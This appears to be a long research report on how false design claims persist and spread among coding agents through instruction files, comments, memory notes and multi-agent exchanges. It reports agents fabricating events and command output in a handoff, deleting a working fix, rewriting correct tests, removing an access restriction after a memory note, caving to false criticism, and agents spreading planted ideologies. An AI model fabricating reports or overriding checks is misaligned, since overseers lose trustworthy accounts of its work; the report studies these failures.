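Code comments rank below instruction files, but models still use them. Vitale, Scalabrino and Guglielmi (2026), in *On the Impact of Code Comments for Automated Bug-Fixing*, trained two small models to repair faulty Java methods. When both the training and test data included descriptive comments, one model's share of exactly correct repairs rose from 3.3% to 9.8% and the other's from 5.6% to 12.8%.

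A language model wrote those comments from the corrected version of each method, which isn't available until someone fixes the bug. The researchers chose the corrected version because comments generated from the faulty one might reflect its errors. An agent documenting an existing codebase has only the current code, including its bugs. It may describe a missing check as intended behaviour, which gives the next agent a reason to leave the bug alone.

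Pan, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Talking to Itself While Coding*, tested what makes a comment useful by taking the comments that three strong models had written at the top of their solutions to programming problems and placing them at the start of four weaker models' answers. Comments from correct solutions raised the weaker models' solve rate by an average of 17.2 percentage points. Comments from failed solutions made no reliable difference. Comments about a different problem lowered the solve rate by 20.8 points, slightly more than random text of the same length did. The weaker models were apparently following what the comments described, even when it had nothing to do with the task.

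The result for failed solutions is hard to interpret because the strong models mostly failed on hard problems that the weaker ones would have failed anyway. A cleaner test used correct comments with only the name of the algorithm or one key step changed. The length, tone and most of the lines stayed the same, but the benefit disappeared in all four models. Qwen3-8B, for example, solved 53.6% of the problems without a comment, 70.8% with the correct comment and 48.2% with the altered one. The comment above the shop's refund handler similarly has only one wrong detail.

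Telling a model to comment more, or in a different style, did not supply the missing knowledge. Across 14 models and ten prompt versions, the best result recovered only about 24% of the gain from a strong model's comments. A team rule that every function needs a comment will therefore produce more comments, but not necessarily more accurate ones. The four weaker models were small and wrote short, self-contained programs, so a large agent that can open other files may be less easily misled.

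### Whether agents question a false premise

Models often fail to challenge a false statement unless someone asks them to look for one. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Refining Critical Thinking in LLM Code Generation*, put faults into 1,800 programming problems by removing necessary information or inserting misleading comments and hints. Without a warning, 15 models pointed out the fault in 12% to 57% of cases, compared with 46% to 81% with a prompt to check the premises first. On the problems with misleading text, which come closest to a false concept, GPT-4.1 improved from 29% to 86%.

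Those models are now old, and the benchmark counts detections only on faulty problems, so it doesn't show how often the same warning makes a model object to a sound problem. Still, the gap suggests that a model can often recognise a false premise that it would otherwise build on.

Newer agents also differ greatly in whether they report that something is missing. Mohammadi and colleagues removed every value that a task depended on. In all eight trials with the Opus model, Claude Code reported that it could not proceed. With Sonnet, it did so in two of eight. With the smaller Haiku model, it created the missing files itself in three of eight trials. GPT-5 in Codex CLI never reported that it could not proceed, and produced a confident but wrong result each time. A team could test its own agent the same way by deleting a necessary value from a copy of the project.

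Noticing a problem doesn't always change what an agent does, as Claude Code's replies about stale files show. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) studies agents that damage correct work after a false accusation. It cites evidence that a model can register a user's claim as false and still agree with it. It also notes that a message's role affects whether models explicitly reject an error in it.

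This makes an agent's agreement weak evidence for a reviewer. *Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents* (2026) measured how often agents wrongly reversed their work after mistaken criticism. When agents reviewed finished work, the rate ranged from 0% to 100% across five configurations. A checklist of claims and a rule for when to revise reduced the highest rate to 33.3%. In interactive coding, the rates without the checklist were 0% to 11.1%. If a reviewer tells an agent that the account-order guarantee is false, the agent may agree even if the guarantee is real. The reviewer can instead ask for the passage in the queue's manual that promises ordered delivery, and check it.

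### Why instruction files barely change success rates

Agents follow instruction files closely, but two studies found little sign that the files help them complete more tasks. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested four pairings of an agent and a model on 300 tasks from SWE-bench and 138 new tasks from 12 lesser-known projects. Compared with having no file, files that the agents generated with commands such as `/init` lowered the success rate by 0.5 percentage points on the first set and 2 points on the second. Files that the projects' developers had committed raised it by 2.4 points. None of these differences was statistically significant, and the generated files increased costs by 20% to 23%.

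*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) compared no file, a file included in every prompt, and a set of documents the agent could consult when needed. Over 288 runs on 17 tasks, Claude Code solved 53.3% with no file and 55.6% with the file always present. Codex solved 58.8% and 56.9%, respectively. The study is too small to rule out a useful benefit. By Khatri's calculation, it had only a 57% chance of detecting a 30-point difference.

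These results are compatible with close obedience, because an agent can follow an instruction and still fail the task. Gloaguen and colleagues found that agents used `uv`, a tool for managing Python packages, 1.6 times per task when the instruction file mentioned it and fewer than 0.01 times when it did not. The files changed how agents worked but did not supply what they needed to succeed. Khatri examined failures that came close to passing and found mistakes in design and precise implementation, none of which was caused by a missing fact that an instruction file could have provided.

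In Xu and Wu's experiment, without the added sentence, Claude Code followed the stale file in 86.4% of its choices, yet the tests passed in all 80 of its runs. They could pass either way because a new feature can work whether it prints or logs its status messages.

A stable success rate is therefore no evidence that an instruction file is harmless. The account-order guarantee could stay in CLAUDE.md for months while every new handler omits the check for a charge and the single-worker tests still pass.

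The same studies suggest that a team loses little by removing descriptions from the file. In Gloaguen and colleagues' experiments, an overview of the codebase did not help agents reach the relevant files sooner, and leaving out particular kinds of content from the generated files did not change the results. But some descriptions help. One of Khatri's projects included a warning that the full test suite took more than 20 minutes. With that warning always present, Claude Code ran the full suite 2.44 times per run on average, down from 3.67. The warning was true, easy to check, and hard to learn from the code without wasting time.

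### Separating rules from descriptions

Xu and Wu distinguish rules for the agent from descriptions of the code. "Run the tests before you commit" is a rule, while "We use print for progress messages" is a description that anyone can check against the code. A description can also be worded like a rule. Someone may write "Use print() for progress messages" to record what the code does at the time, and the line will still look like a command after the code has changed.

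A reviewer can ask whether a sentence could become false without the software's owners changing their minds. If it could, the sentence contains a description. For example, "Do not check for a charge in refund handlers, because the account-order guarantee covers it" combines a decision that belongs to the owners with a claim about the queue that a reviewer can check in the queue's manual. Putting both in one instruction makes the claim seem as authoritative as the decision.

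| Line in the shop's instruction file | What can settle it | What to do with it |
|---|---|---|
| "Run the tests before you commit" | The owners' decision | Keep it |
| "Use print() for progress messages" | The existing code, unless the owners want to change it | Delete it if it is out of date, or state it as a decision with a reason |
| "The queue delivers each account's events in order" | The queue's manual | Remove it until someone has checked, then keep it near the code with its source |
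| "Put new refund code in the settlement coherence layer" | A person who can define the layer | Remove it until someone defines the term |

Recording the reason for each instruction makes an instruction file easier to clean up later. In *Why Does CLAUDE.md Keep Growing?* (2026), AI maintainers revised a set of instructions over 51 rounds. The instructions ended up 211.3% larger than necessary without recorded reasons and 1.4% larger with them, and both versions satisfied the same share of hidden requirements. But an agent that can invent a guarantee can also invent a reason for it, so a reviewer should look for reasons that cite outside evidence.

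Unchecked descriptions are most dangerous in files that every session loads, and a file that an agent drafted with `/init` probably contains some. Gloaguen and colleagues recommend omitting generated files for now and limiting human-written ones to necessary instructions that aren't already in the README. Moving an unchecked claim to a separate document reduces the number of sessions that load it but doesn't make it safe, because the agents that Mohammadi and colleagues tested followed a separate document just as closely.

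It also helps to state which source takes precedence when sources conflict. Xu and Wu's sentence takes little effort to add, and it makes agents report conflicts that someone can then correct. Few teams seem to correct their files otherwise. Xu and Wu cite a survey of 441 company repositories in which 73.8% of AI configuration files had never changed after the first commit. Tools that detect outdated documentation can find some of the errors, but only when someone runs them.

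A team that is changing a convention needs an exception, such as "We are moving from print to logging, so use logging in new code even where older modules print". Xu and Wu did not test such exceptions. They also tested the sentence only in a user's own instruction file, so its effect in a shared project file is unknown.

### When the code contains the false concept

Telling agents to follow the code helps only when the documentation and the code disagree and the code is right. The shop's design note, comments and handlers all agree about the account-order guarantee, so an agent looking for inconsistencies within the project would find none. The queue's manual contradicts the guarantee, but no agent has opened it.

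The rule can even preserve the false concept after someone corrects the documentation. Suppose a programmer reads the manual and changes the architecture document to require a check for the charge before every refund, but the two existing handlers still lack that check. An agent assigned to write a third handler finds that the document and the code disagree, and follows the code as instructed. The new handler repeats the error, though the agent's final reply should mention the conflict, which gives a person another chance to notice.

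*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) tested agents on chains of 20 requests drawn from the histories of real projects. Agents that completed most requests individually completed only about half of the chains, because they built later work on earlier mistakes they had not noticed. When asked to review code, they could barely distinguish correct code from incorrect code. Agent-written code that had passed verification was nearly as good a base for later work as human code, so the problem was the lack of verification, not who wrote the code. The study concerns faulty implementations, but a false guarantee can be harder to detect because the code may do exactly what its writer intended.

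A safer rule would tell agents to follow existing code only for conventions, such as how the project names its functions, formats its messages and signals errors. Code can't establish how an outside product behaves or what the owners want. Nobody appears to have tested such a rule. Until someone does, a programmer who corrects a false statement in a document should also correct the code that relies on it in the same change, so that the next agent doesn't have to choose between them.

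## How a false statement persists in a project's notes and code

An agent reads a project's notes and code, acts on them and writes more of both, which later sessions then read. An uncorrected false statement can spread through the project this way or fade from it, depending largely on how often agents repeat what they have read. No published study appears to have measured this for design concepts in working codebases. The best evidence comes from simpler systems, in which a model answers questions from a store of notes that it also writes.

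### Two first-hand accounts

*When Your AI Pair Programmer Starts Making Sh\*t Up*, a blog post by therealjhuber, describes a hobby app for which Claude Code wrote changes and Codex reviewed them. On 30 May 2026, Claude began to report events that had not happened. It described an attempted prompt injection in a draft pull request and withdrew the claim two minutes later. It then reported much the same attack to the developer, who chose to investigate before asking whether it was real. Next, the developer asked for a handoff document, a summary that would let a new session continue the work, and told Claude to include no hallucinations. Claude wrote in the document that a command had returned a long run of consecutive integers, when it had returned an empty list.

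Claude noticed the mistake when it reread the document. If it hadn't, the next session would have started with a false report about the project's tools, in the one document meant to be trustworthy. The ban on hallucinations didn't prevent the error. therealjhuber recommends that every claim in a handoff document include how it was verified and a command to repeat the check. Here, rerunning the original command would have shown that the output was invented.

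A false belief can also pass through the loop as code, without being stated in a sentence. *Memory Isn't Learning* (Meiklejohn, 2026) describes an app for concertgoers in which a background task was supposed to mark each show as live at its start time. Claude wrote the code as if the database driver returned dates like "2026-03-21", the format shown by the database's command-line tool. The driver actually returned "2026-03-21T00:00:00Z", so the task couldn't read any date, and for 24 hours it ran every minute and did nothing.

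An emergency fix made the query convert its dates and times to plain text. The next day, about twelve hours after the fix, Claude opened a pull request that removed the conversion and added a companion task, which marked shows as finished and used the original faulty query. A later repair changed how both tasks read dates but left the old conversion in one of them, so that task failed silently again. Meiklejohn discovered the failure when he noticed that no show had gone live for two days. The last repair added tests that put a show into a real database, run the task and check whether the show's status changes.

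Meiklejohn describes this as copying a broken pattern. But the first task already contained the fix when Claude wrote the companion, so Claude may have produced the usual-looking query from its training again and then changed the repaired one to match. Either way, the fix was easy to lose because a conversion to text looks unnecessary to anyone who believes the driver already returns text, and Meiklejohn mentions no written explanation of why it was there.

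Meiklejohn also argues that the notes Claude saves never change its behaviour, but the account only partly supports this. Claude later made the mistake of merging a change without waiting for the tests again, but it had never saved a note about the earlier incident.

A note that was true when written can also mislead a later session. In *The Memory Trap* (2026), a note from a task that involved deleting a scratch file led Claude Opus 4.7 to remove a step that restricted access to confidential case files in all ten trials. Another test used a fraud check that wrongly flagged a payment only when every warning sign was present. The agent rewrote a correct test when given any of six notes that Sonnet 5 had written during earlier harmless tasks. Without a note, it kept the test's expected values in all 12 sessions. In a real project, the rewritten test would then become part of the project's record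 and make the faulty check look intentional.

### The arithmetic of a growing set of notes

Suppose a project has 10 notes, 3 of them false, and agents add 10 more without deleting any. If each new note has a 60% chance of being false, the expected number of false notes rises from 3 to 9, and their expected share rises from 30% to 45%. If the chance is 10%, the expected number still rises to 4, but the expected share falls to 20%.

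More generally, if *F* of *n* notes are false and agents add *m* notes that are each false with probability *q*, the expected false share is

(*F* + *qm*) / (*n* + *m*)

As notes are added, the share moves towards *q* because the original notes make up less of the total. After 90 additions, the share would be 57% in the first case and 12% in the second. If *q* is fixed, a few early false notes have little lasting effect.

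But *q* isn't fixed if agents base new notes on old ones. If an agent picks an existing note at random and repeats it, the chance that its new note is false equals the current false share, so the expected share stays at 30% however many notes it adds. The share tends to fall if agents repeat false notes less readily than this, and to rise if they repeat them more readily. An early false note can then affect all the notes that follow, because it changes the chance that the next one is false.

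### How often models copy their own false notes

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway*, measured how that chance changes with what the model has just read. They invented companies and gave each a figure, such as a revenue of 68.91 million, so that no model could know the answer from training. The false version of each figure differed from the true one by a single digit. A store began with 10 records, usually 9 of them false. At each step, the program drew 8 records at random for the model to read, asked it a plain question about the company, and added its answer to the store. The store was append-only (nothing was ever removed), so after 150 steps it held about 160 records.

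The study uses these symbols:

- *n* is the number of records in the store, and *f* is the share of them that are false.
- *k* is the number of records the model reads at each step, which was 8.
- φ is the share of those *k* records that are false.
- γ(φ), the copy function, is the probability that the model then writes a false answer.

When a store has false share *f*, that share changes by about (γ_eff(*f*) − *f*)/*n* per step, where γ_eff(*f*) is the average of γ(φ) over the samples the store can produce. The arithmetic is the same as before, except that *q* now depends on the store. The false share moves towards the current chance of a false answer, more slowly as the store grows.

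The models differed greatly in how many false records it took to mislead them. These are two of the five open-weight models that Chen and colleagues tested, over 44 companies each:

| False records among the 8 read | Gemma 3 27B wrote a false answer | Qwen3 8B wrote a false answer |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3% | 54% |
| 5 | 4% | 68% |
| 6 | 10% | 88% |
| 7 | 93% | 90% |
| 8 | 100% | 100% |
| **Runs that ended mostly false** | **30 of 44** | **44 of 44** |

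Gemma almost always answered correctly when at least two of the eight sampled records were true, and almost never when only one was. Since 9 of the 10 starting records were false, its first sample always contained at least seven false ones. It could recover only if it happened to write a few true answers early, which raised the share of true records in later samples.

The runs therefore tended to end near one of two extremes. Of 220 runs that began 90% false, 173 ended more than half false, 39 ended at most 31% false, and only 8 ended in between. Chen and colleagues compared two Gemma runs in which seven of the first eight records were false. In one run, Gemma's first answer was true, and it went on to write the truth 148 times out of 150. In the other, its first answer was false, and it repeated that answer almost every time, leaving the store 99% false. To check that the split came from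 the copying, they replaced the model with a program that wrote a falsehood 30% of the time, whatever the store contained. More than a third of those runs ended between 35% and 50% false, as the fixed-*q* arithmetic would suggest.

Chance explained only part of the variation in outcomes. Each run in a model's set used a different company and figure, and that choice accounted for 58% of the variation, compared with 6% for the choice of model. Chen and colleagues can't fully explain why the first few steps matter so much. In 12 of the first 15 runs, the direction after two steps matched the final outcome, and predictions made at step 30 were no more accurate.

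Stronger models did no better. The store ended mostly false in all 20 runs with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and in 14 of 20 with GPT-4o. Even when only 1 of the 10 starting records was false, Gemma's store ended mostly false in 10 of 20 runs. That is hard to reconcile with the main runs, where Gemma repeated a lone false record only about 3% of the time, so its chance of copying a false record may also depend on how the store began.

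### The threshold, and the test on real facts

A threshold follows from asking when a rare falsehood will spread. If a small share *f* of the records is false, a sample of *k* records contains a false one with probability of about *kf*. Suppose the model copies a lone false record with probability γ(1/*k*) and never errs when all the records are true. The next record is then false with probability of about *kf* × γ(1/*k*). The false share grows if this is more than *f*, which means if

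γ(1/*k*) > 1/*k*

With eight records per sample, the threshold is 12.5%. When an agent reads more notes at once, each false note gets more chances to be copied, so a falsehood can spread at a lower copying rate.

Chen and colleagues tested this on 36 real places and their capitals from Wikidata. Each run started with 10 records, one of which was false and gave another real capital as the answer. In 353 of 360 runs, comparing the run's copying rate with 12.5% correctly indicated whether the false share rose or fell.

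The figure is less impressive than it sounds because only about 19 of the 360 runs ended mostly false. A rule that always predicted a decline could have been right in as many as 341. The copying rate also came from the same run whose direction it was used to predict, so the test is better evidence that the threshold explains a run's direction than that it can forecast it.

Models repeated falsehoods less often about real facts than about invented companies. When all eight records were false, models repeated the falsehood 71% of the time for the capitals they knew least well and 41% of the time for those they knew best, compared with 100% for invented companies. Of the runs on real facts that began 90% false, about 17% ended mostly false, compared with 71% and 82% for the same two models on invented companies. The false answers also differed in kind, so prior knowledge may not explain the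 whole gap.

A private codebase is probably more like the invented companies than the capitals. A model may know enough about a popular queue product to doubt the account-order guarantee, but it has no prior knowledge for checking a note that mentions the shop's "settlement coherence layer".

### When to check, and what to check against

Chen and colleagues then tried several ways to limit false entries in a store. In the first, 15 of the 150 steps added the correct answer regardless of what the model would have written, to simulate a person checking a fact. All the stores began with 90% of their entries false, and only the timing of the checks differed.

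| When the correct answers arrived | Ended mostly false with 15 checks | Ended mostly false with 45 checks |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 20% | 7% |
| Spread evenly | 33% | 20% |
| At the end | 40% | 47% |

With no checks, 47% of runs ended mostly false, so 45 late checks didn't help. Each result comes from only 15 runs, but early checks also did better in a repeat with 220 runs per schedule.

Adding true records early works better because the store is still small. If 9 of its 10 records are false, adding 15 true ones reduces the false share to 9 of 25, or 36%, and the model reads mostly true records from then on. If the same 15 arrive after 135 steps, the store may already contain 144 false records out of 145. The false share then falls only to 90%, and the model has no steps left to benefit from the change. For the shop, checking the queue's manual takes the same effort when the account-order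 guarantee first appears as it does a year later, but the early check keeps the guarantee from being repeated in later comments and handlers.

A second method was a gate that accepted a new answer only if it agreed with the majority of the records the model had just read. The gate helped, or at least did no harm, when the store was mostly true. When the store began mostly false, the results were about 99% false for every model, because the gate rejected true answers that might have corrected the store. In a project where five files repeat the account-order guarantee, the gate would reject a correct note that a refund can arrive before its charge.

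Labels showing where each record came from reduced contamination in only two of five models. One model's copying rate fell from 80% to 22%, while another's rose from 31% to 58%. Randomly assigned labels left stores 86% false on average, which is closer to the result with deliberately misleading labels than to the midpoint between the results with misleading and accurate ones. Chen and colleagues conclude that a label helps only if it correlates with whether the record is true. A label such as "Checked against the queue's manual, section 4" can therefore help separate true notes from false ones if somebody did check, whereas "Written by an agent" can't if agents wrote all the notes.

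Replacing one of the eight records with the model's own previous answer gave no clear benefit in stores where most records were false, and two models moved strongly in opposite directions there.

### Why another gate succeeded

The result for the majority gate seems to conflict with *ConsistencyGate* (Zhang and Li, 2026), which reports that a similar gate reduces contamination. Before an agent stores a fact, the gate prompts a model five times to rate, from 0 to 1, how strongly the available text supports it. The agent stores the fact only if the average rating is at least 0.7.

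Zhang and Li tested this on sets of facts, half of them false. On short synthetic texts, the gate cut the share of the agent's stored facts that were false from 50% to 1.2%. On two sets of real conversations, it cut the share to 34.1% and 36.7%.

The two gates check new statements against different things. In the synthetic test, the model checked each fact against its supposed source text. In the conversation tests, Zhang and Li had already put the correct version of every tested fact into memory, so the gate could check new statements against it. Chen and colleagues' gate used only the records the model had drawn, which were mostly its own earlier mistakes. A gate can therefore help if it has outside evidence to check against, but it can entrench an error if it has only the agents' own notes.

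Repeating the question is no substitute for that evidence, since raising the number of queries from one to ten improved precision by at most two percentage points. Zhang and Li warn that consistency with a source is only a proxy for correctness, and that the gate may accept plausible errors when the source doesn't settle the question.

The strict gate also rejected 42% of the correct facts on one of the conversation sets, mainly because the conversations only implied them. Many true statements about a codebase are also implied rather than stated. For example, the requirement that every handler tolerate repeated messages may follow from three files together without appearing in any of them.

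### Storing more than one explanation

*Belief Memory* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tries to prevent an early guess from becoming the only explanation on record. In its example, an agent's calls to an outside service time out several times, so the agent saves the note "API X failed" and stops using the service. The service may only have been limiting how often the agent could call it, but the agent no longer makes the calls that would reveal this, so the note remains uncorrected.

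Their system would store both explanations, an outage and a temporary limit, each with its own score. When a new observation supports an explanation whose score is *p*, the score becomes

1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − Δ), up to a maximum of 0.99

where Δ is the strength of the new evidence, as judged by a language model. A score of 0.7 and evidence of strength 0.5 give 0.85. If an observation supports a rival explanation instead, the score drops to 0.25. The agent sees the competing explanations together with their scores when it next consults its memory.

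In a text-based simulation of household tasks, agents with this memory completed 59.9% of tasks, compared with 54.0% for the best competing memory system and 22.4% with no memory. When Liao and colleagues planted false conclusions, their system corrected them nearly twice as often as a memory that stored one conclusion per question, and needed 4.75 steps on average.

These agents kept receiving new observations from the simulated house, which could contradict a false note. Nothing contradicted the false notes in Chen and colleagues' stores, and it is unclear how reliable the scores would be without such observations. The formula treats each piece of evidence as independent, so if the system counted three restatements of one note as evidence of strength 0.5 each, the score would rise from 0.7 to 0.96 without any new information. Chen and colleagues propose testing this scoring rule in their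 own setup but have not yet done so. Liao and colleagues acknowledge that the scores are a model's judgements rather than measured probabilities.

A project can use the same idea without the scoring. A note such as "The worker timed out three times on Tuesday; cause unknown, possibly a rate limit" records the observation and leaves the explanation open, whereas "The payment service does not support batch requests" gives a later agent no reason to try again.

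### How a code repository differs from an append-only store

People and agents can delete false notes from a repository, which can lower the false share faster than adding correct notes. If 9 of 20 notes are false, deleting 6 of the false ones lowers the share to 3 of 14, or about 21%. It would take 22 additional true notes to reach the same share without deleting any. Chen and colleagues' ceiling near 99% and their split between two extremes both depend on nothing leaving the store. They cite separate work in which memory entries get replaced and the proportion of errors settles at a steady level.

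Deletion can also remove correct information. An append-only store always keeps the original true record, and the model sometimes still finds it. When 90% of the records were false, Gemma answered 19% of questions correctly on a single attempt, but 62% correctly at least once in eight attempts. A repository's current files can lose the correct version entirely. When Claude deleted the working date conversion from Meiklejohn's app, it remained only in the version history.

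Rewriting notes doesn't reliably remove false claims. *KEEPER* (2026) describes how an incorrect claim can survive, alongside facts that are still valid, when a model repeatedly condenses its old notes into new ones. An agent asked to tidy the architecture document may shorten it but leave in the account-order guarantee. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026) suggests keeping the record of what happened in earlier tasks and discarding the general lessons after each use, so that the agent works them out again when it needs them. A faulty lesson is then less likely to become the basis for the next one. For a codebase, this would mean keeping test logs and command output longer than an agent's conclusions about them.

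Coding agents load the instruction file in every session and search for other notes, rather than reading notes at random. Chen and colleagues tried a search tool that ranked records by similarity to the question. In a preliminary check, it returned the same eight records at every step. With this tool, the share of runs that ended mostly false fell from 53% to 3% for stores that began 10% false, but rose from just over 90% to 100% for stores that began 90% false. This comparison used only two models with ten runs each, but it suggests that repeatedly reading the same notes reinforces whatever they contain. A false line in an instruction file could therefore outweigh many correct comments that agents rarely read.

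A coding agent can expose some false notes by running code. When a false claim causes no error, as with the account-order guarantee, a codebase behaves more like Chen and colleagues' stores. Nobody has measured how often deployed projects drift towards either extreme, and these percentages can't be used as estimates for a particular codebase.

A team could measure how often its own agents copy false statements by planting harmless ones in a copy of the project and counting how many fresh sessions repeat them or build on them. The team would need more than a handful of statements. When Chen and colleagues used copying rates from only three invented companies, their simulation predicted that 9% of Gemma's runs would end mostly false. The actual figure across 44 companies was 68%, and the simulation predicted 61% when it used rates measured on all 44.

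## How a false concept passes from one agent to another

A model that rereads its own notes can repeat its mistakes. A false statement can also reach other agents through shared files, messages or finished work that they use as an example. The clearest documented case involves an invented software package. Most other evidence comes from experiments with planted facts, unreliable witnesses and copied cheating, which only partly resemble invented design concepts.

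### The package that did not exist

In *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands*, Charlie Eriksen describes registering `react-codeshift` on npm, the public registry for JavaScript packages, on 14 January 2026. Nobody had published a package under that name before, but 237 GitHub repositories already contained instructions for agents to run it.

Eriksen, who writes for the security company Aikido, traced all of them to one commit of 17 October 2025, which added 47 skills (reusable instructions for agents) to a public repository. A language model had generated the skills, and Eriksen saw no sign of human review. At least two contained the command `npx react-codeshift`, which downloads and runs a package of that name. The model had apparently merged the names of two real tools for rewriting code automatically, `jscodeshift` and `react-codemod`.

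About 100 of the copies were forks (duplicates of a whole repository) that still had the file in its original place. One user copied it into more than 30 repositories. Others moved it to new folders, and someone translated it into Japanese. In one copy, someone edited the line to replace `npx` with `bunx`, an equivalent command, but left the invented name in it. Most of the spread was ordinary file copying, which doesn't require anyone to read or believe the line, although Eriksen calls it "agents teaching agents".

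Eriksen found the name by collecting `npx` commands from public documentation and, from December, GitHub, then checking whether each package existed on npm. Once registered, the empty package had about 74 downloads on the first day, which is normal because automatic scanners fetch every new package. Downloads of such packages usually then stop, but this one kept getting one to four a day. Eriksen attributes these to agents following the skills, though the download count isn't enough to tell who ran the command.

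Now that `react-codeshift` is registered, looking up the name no longer reveals that it was invented. A reviewer would have to check who published the package and what it contains, as Eriksen recommends for every package. An invented guarantee about a queue is harder to expose, because no registry lists such guarantees.

### What a second opinion is worth

Before January, a GitHub search for `react-codeshift` would have returned 237 apparent endorsements, all with a single origin. Agents can also agree on a falsehood without copying a file. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes two ways this happens. Agents that share a base model, training or a prompt tend to make the same errors separately, and agents that talk to one another tend to move towards the others' apparent views.

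A small calculation shows how much shared errors matter. Suppose two agents answer yes-or-no questions, and each is wrong with probability *e*. Let *r* be the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if one agent's mistakes tell us nothing about the other's and 1 if they always go wrong together. Then

chance that both are wrong = *e*² + *re*(1 − *e*)

chance that both are right = (1 − *e*)² + *re*(1 − *e*)

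If each agent is wrong 20% of the time, the results are as follows.

| Correlation between errors | Both right | Both wrong | Share of agreed answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64% | 4% | 5.9% |
| 0.39 | 70.2% | 10.2% | 12.7% |
| 1 | 80% | 20% | 20% |

If a second agent agrees with the first and their errors are independent, the risk of error falls from 20% to about 6%. If their errors have a correlation of 0.39, the risk falls only to about 13%, and with a correlation of 1 it stays at 20%.

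The middle value comes from Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, who had nine models judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Kohli counted an answer as wrong if it differed from the majority of 100 human annotators. For *N* judges whose errors have average correlation *r*, the number of independent judges that would be equally informative is about

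*N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)*r*)

Nine judges with a correlation of 0.391 are equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. Adding more similar models can't raise this above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. All nine models agreed on 319 of 1,000 items and were wrong on 9.1% of those, whereas independent judges of the same accuracy would have been wrong on about 0.02%. Some items were ambiguous, so the annotators' majority is not always a reliable standard. But even on the 179 items where at least 80% of annotators agreed, the nine models were equivalent to only 2.7 independent judges.

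Choosing models from different companies helped little. The average correlation was 0.44 within a model family and 0.39 between families. The most similar pair was Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the overall average to 0.46.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a multiple-choice question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, even though at least one model was right on 98.4%. Asking one model many times doesn't solve the problem either. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) reports that a vote among repeated answers from one model settles on whatever answer that model gives most often.

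These studies tested general judgement and knowledge, not claims about a codebase, and they didn't give the models a false document to rely on. If two agents in the online shop both take the account-order guarantee from the same design note, the correlation between their errors on that point is close to 1, whichever companies made the models.

### The same choice without any contact

Agents can invent the same thing separately. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which 30 agents built on the same model started building a game at the same time. Eighteen created a branch (a separate line of work in version control) named "mvp-game-loop". In a writing workshop with no set subject, several agents in several runs titled their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". When Anthropic asked another group to each create something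 impressive, more than half built either a ray tracer (a program that renders images by simulating light) or a compiler that can compile itself. Agents with similar projects hit similar failures, although they could have warned one another.

When the same unfamiliar term appears in two sessions that never shared a file, it may be one model's habit, like the "spine" that Wayne kept finding in AI-written specifications. Anthropic expects agents in real use to vary more because their contexts will differ, but agents working on the same codebase often have much the same context.

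### Whom agents believe

Anthropic also tested whether a Claude model can work out which of its sources is unreliable. The model had to make 10 to 15 decisions, such as which of two routes to take, about a world it could not observe. Four scripted scouts each reported on part of that world, and one of them lied at a fixed rate. The reports overlapped, so a lie would eventually contradict an honest report. Nobody told the model that a scout might lie.

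Accuracy fell as the dishonest scout lied more often. Claude Mythos 5 stayed near 85%, while the Sonnet models fell to 62%. Anthropic compared the listeners with a policy of trusting every report and with an ideal listener that detected every lie. Newer models closed more of the accuracy gap between the two, and this ordering held in four scenarios.

That is encouraging for cases where sources contradict each other. But the shop's documents are all consistent about the account-order guarantee, so even Mythos 5 would find no contradiction in them.

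In a second experiment, groups of four agents discussed a choice between two options, such as two job candidates, and then voted. The facts known to all four agents favored the wrong option, but individual agents held other facts that should have settled the matter the other way, and they had to persuade the rest of the group. Over 400 trials per model, a majority chose the right option about 85% of the time in groups of Mythos 5 agents, but only 17% to 36% of the time in groups of the other Claude models, although a single agent given all the facts was right almost every time. Random voting would produce a majority for the right option in 31% of trials, counting ties as failures, so most of these other groups did about as well as chance or worse.

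Anthropic notes that human groups fail in the same way, because people don't share what only they know, or don't press it once a consensus forms. In a software team, the agent that has read the queue's manual might mention what it found, then defer to three colleagues that have read only the design note. Making agents generally more suspicious would not help, since an agent quicker to distrust a lying scout may also distrust a lone colleague who is right.

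*When Truth Is Distributed* (2026) measured how true and false testimony compete within a group that includes a deceptive agent. Of the members that held only the true evidence after the first round, 83% had also picked up the false testimony by the second, while only 38% of those that began with the false testimony picked up the true evidence. By the third round, agents had passed the false testimony along chains averaging 2.66 steps, compared with 1.33 for the true evidence. A coding agent that invents a guarantee isn't lying, but the agents that read its note can't distinguish its mistake from a lie.

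### False technical claims in software teams

*AgentCollabBench* (Mazumder, Dipta and colleagues, 2026) came closest to testing how an invented guarantee spreads. It put a false technical statement into one agent's context at the start of a task in software engineering, data engineering or running software systems, then counted how many of the other agents' later responses endorsed or relied on it. The share ranged from 17.7% for GPT 4.1 mini to 40.3% for Llama 3.1 8B, and more plausible falsehoods spread further. All four models were small and well behind current coding agents, so the rates for current agents are probably lower. Another model scored the responses, though it agreed with human raters in at least 84% of cases.

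The same study suggests how a correction can get lost. In one example, an agent passes on the name of a verified container image (a packaged program ready to run), while a second agent specifies a different image. A third agent combines their work into a valid configuration that omits the verified image. Across the four models, such losses were more common when one agent merged several reports than when agents worked in sequence. The merging agent tended to drop a requirement that appeared in only one report.

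In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) measured whether agents adopted an idea as their own. They gave one of six coding agents an ideology and an urge to spread it, and counted another agent as converted only if it clearly advocated the ideology in its own memory file. Advocacy for the welfare of AI systems spread among agents of most models tested, but Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 resisted the idea that AI should dominate people. A brief warning about self-propagating ideas made agents almost immune.

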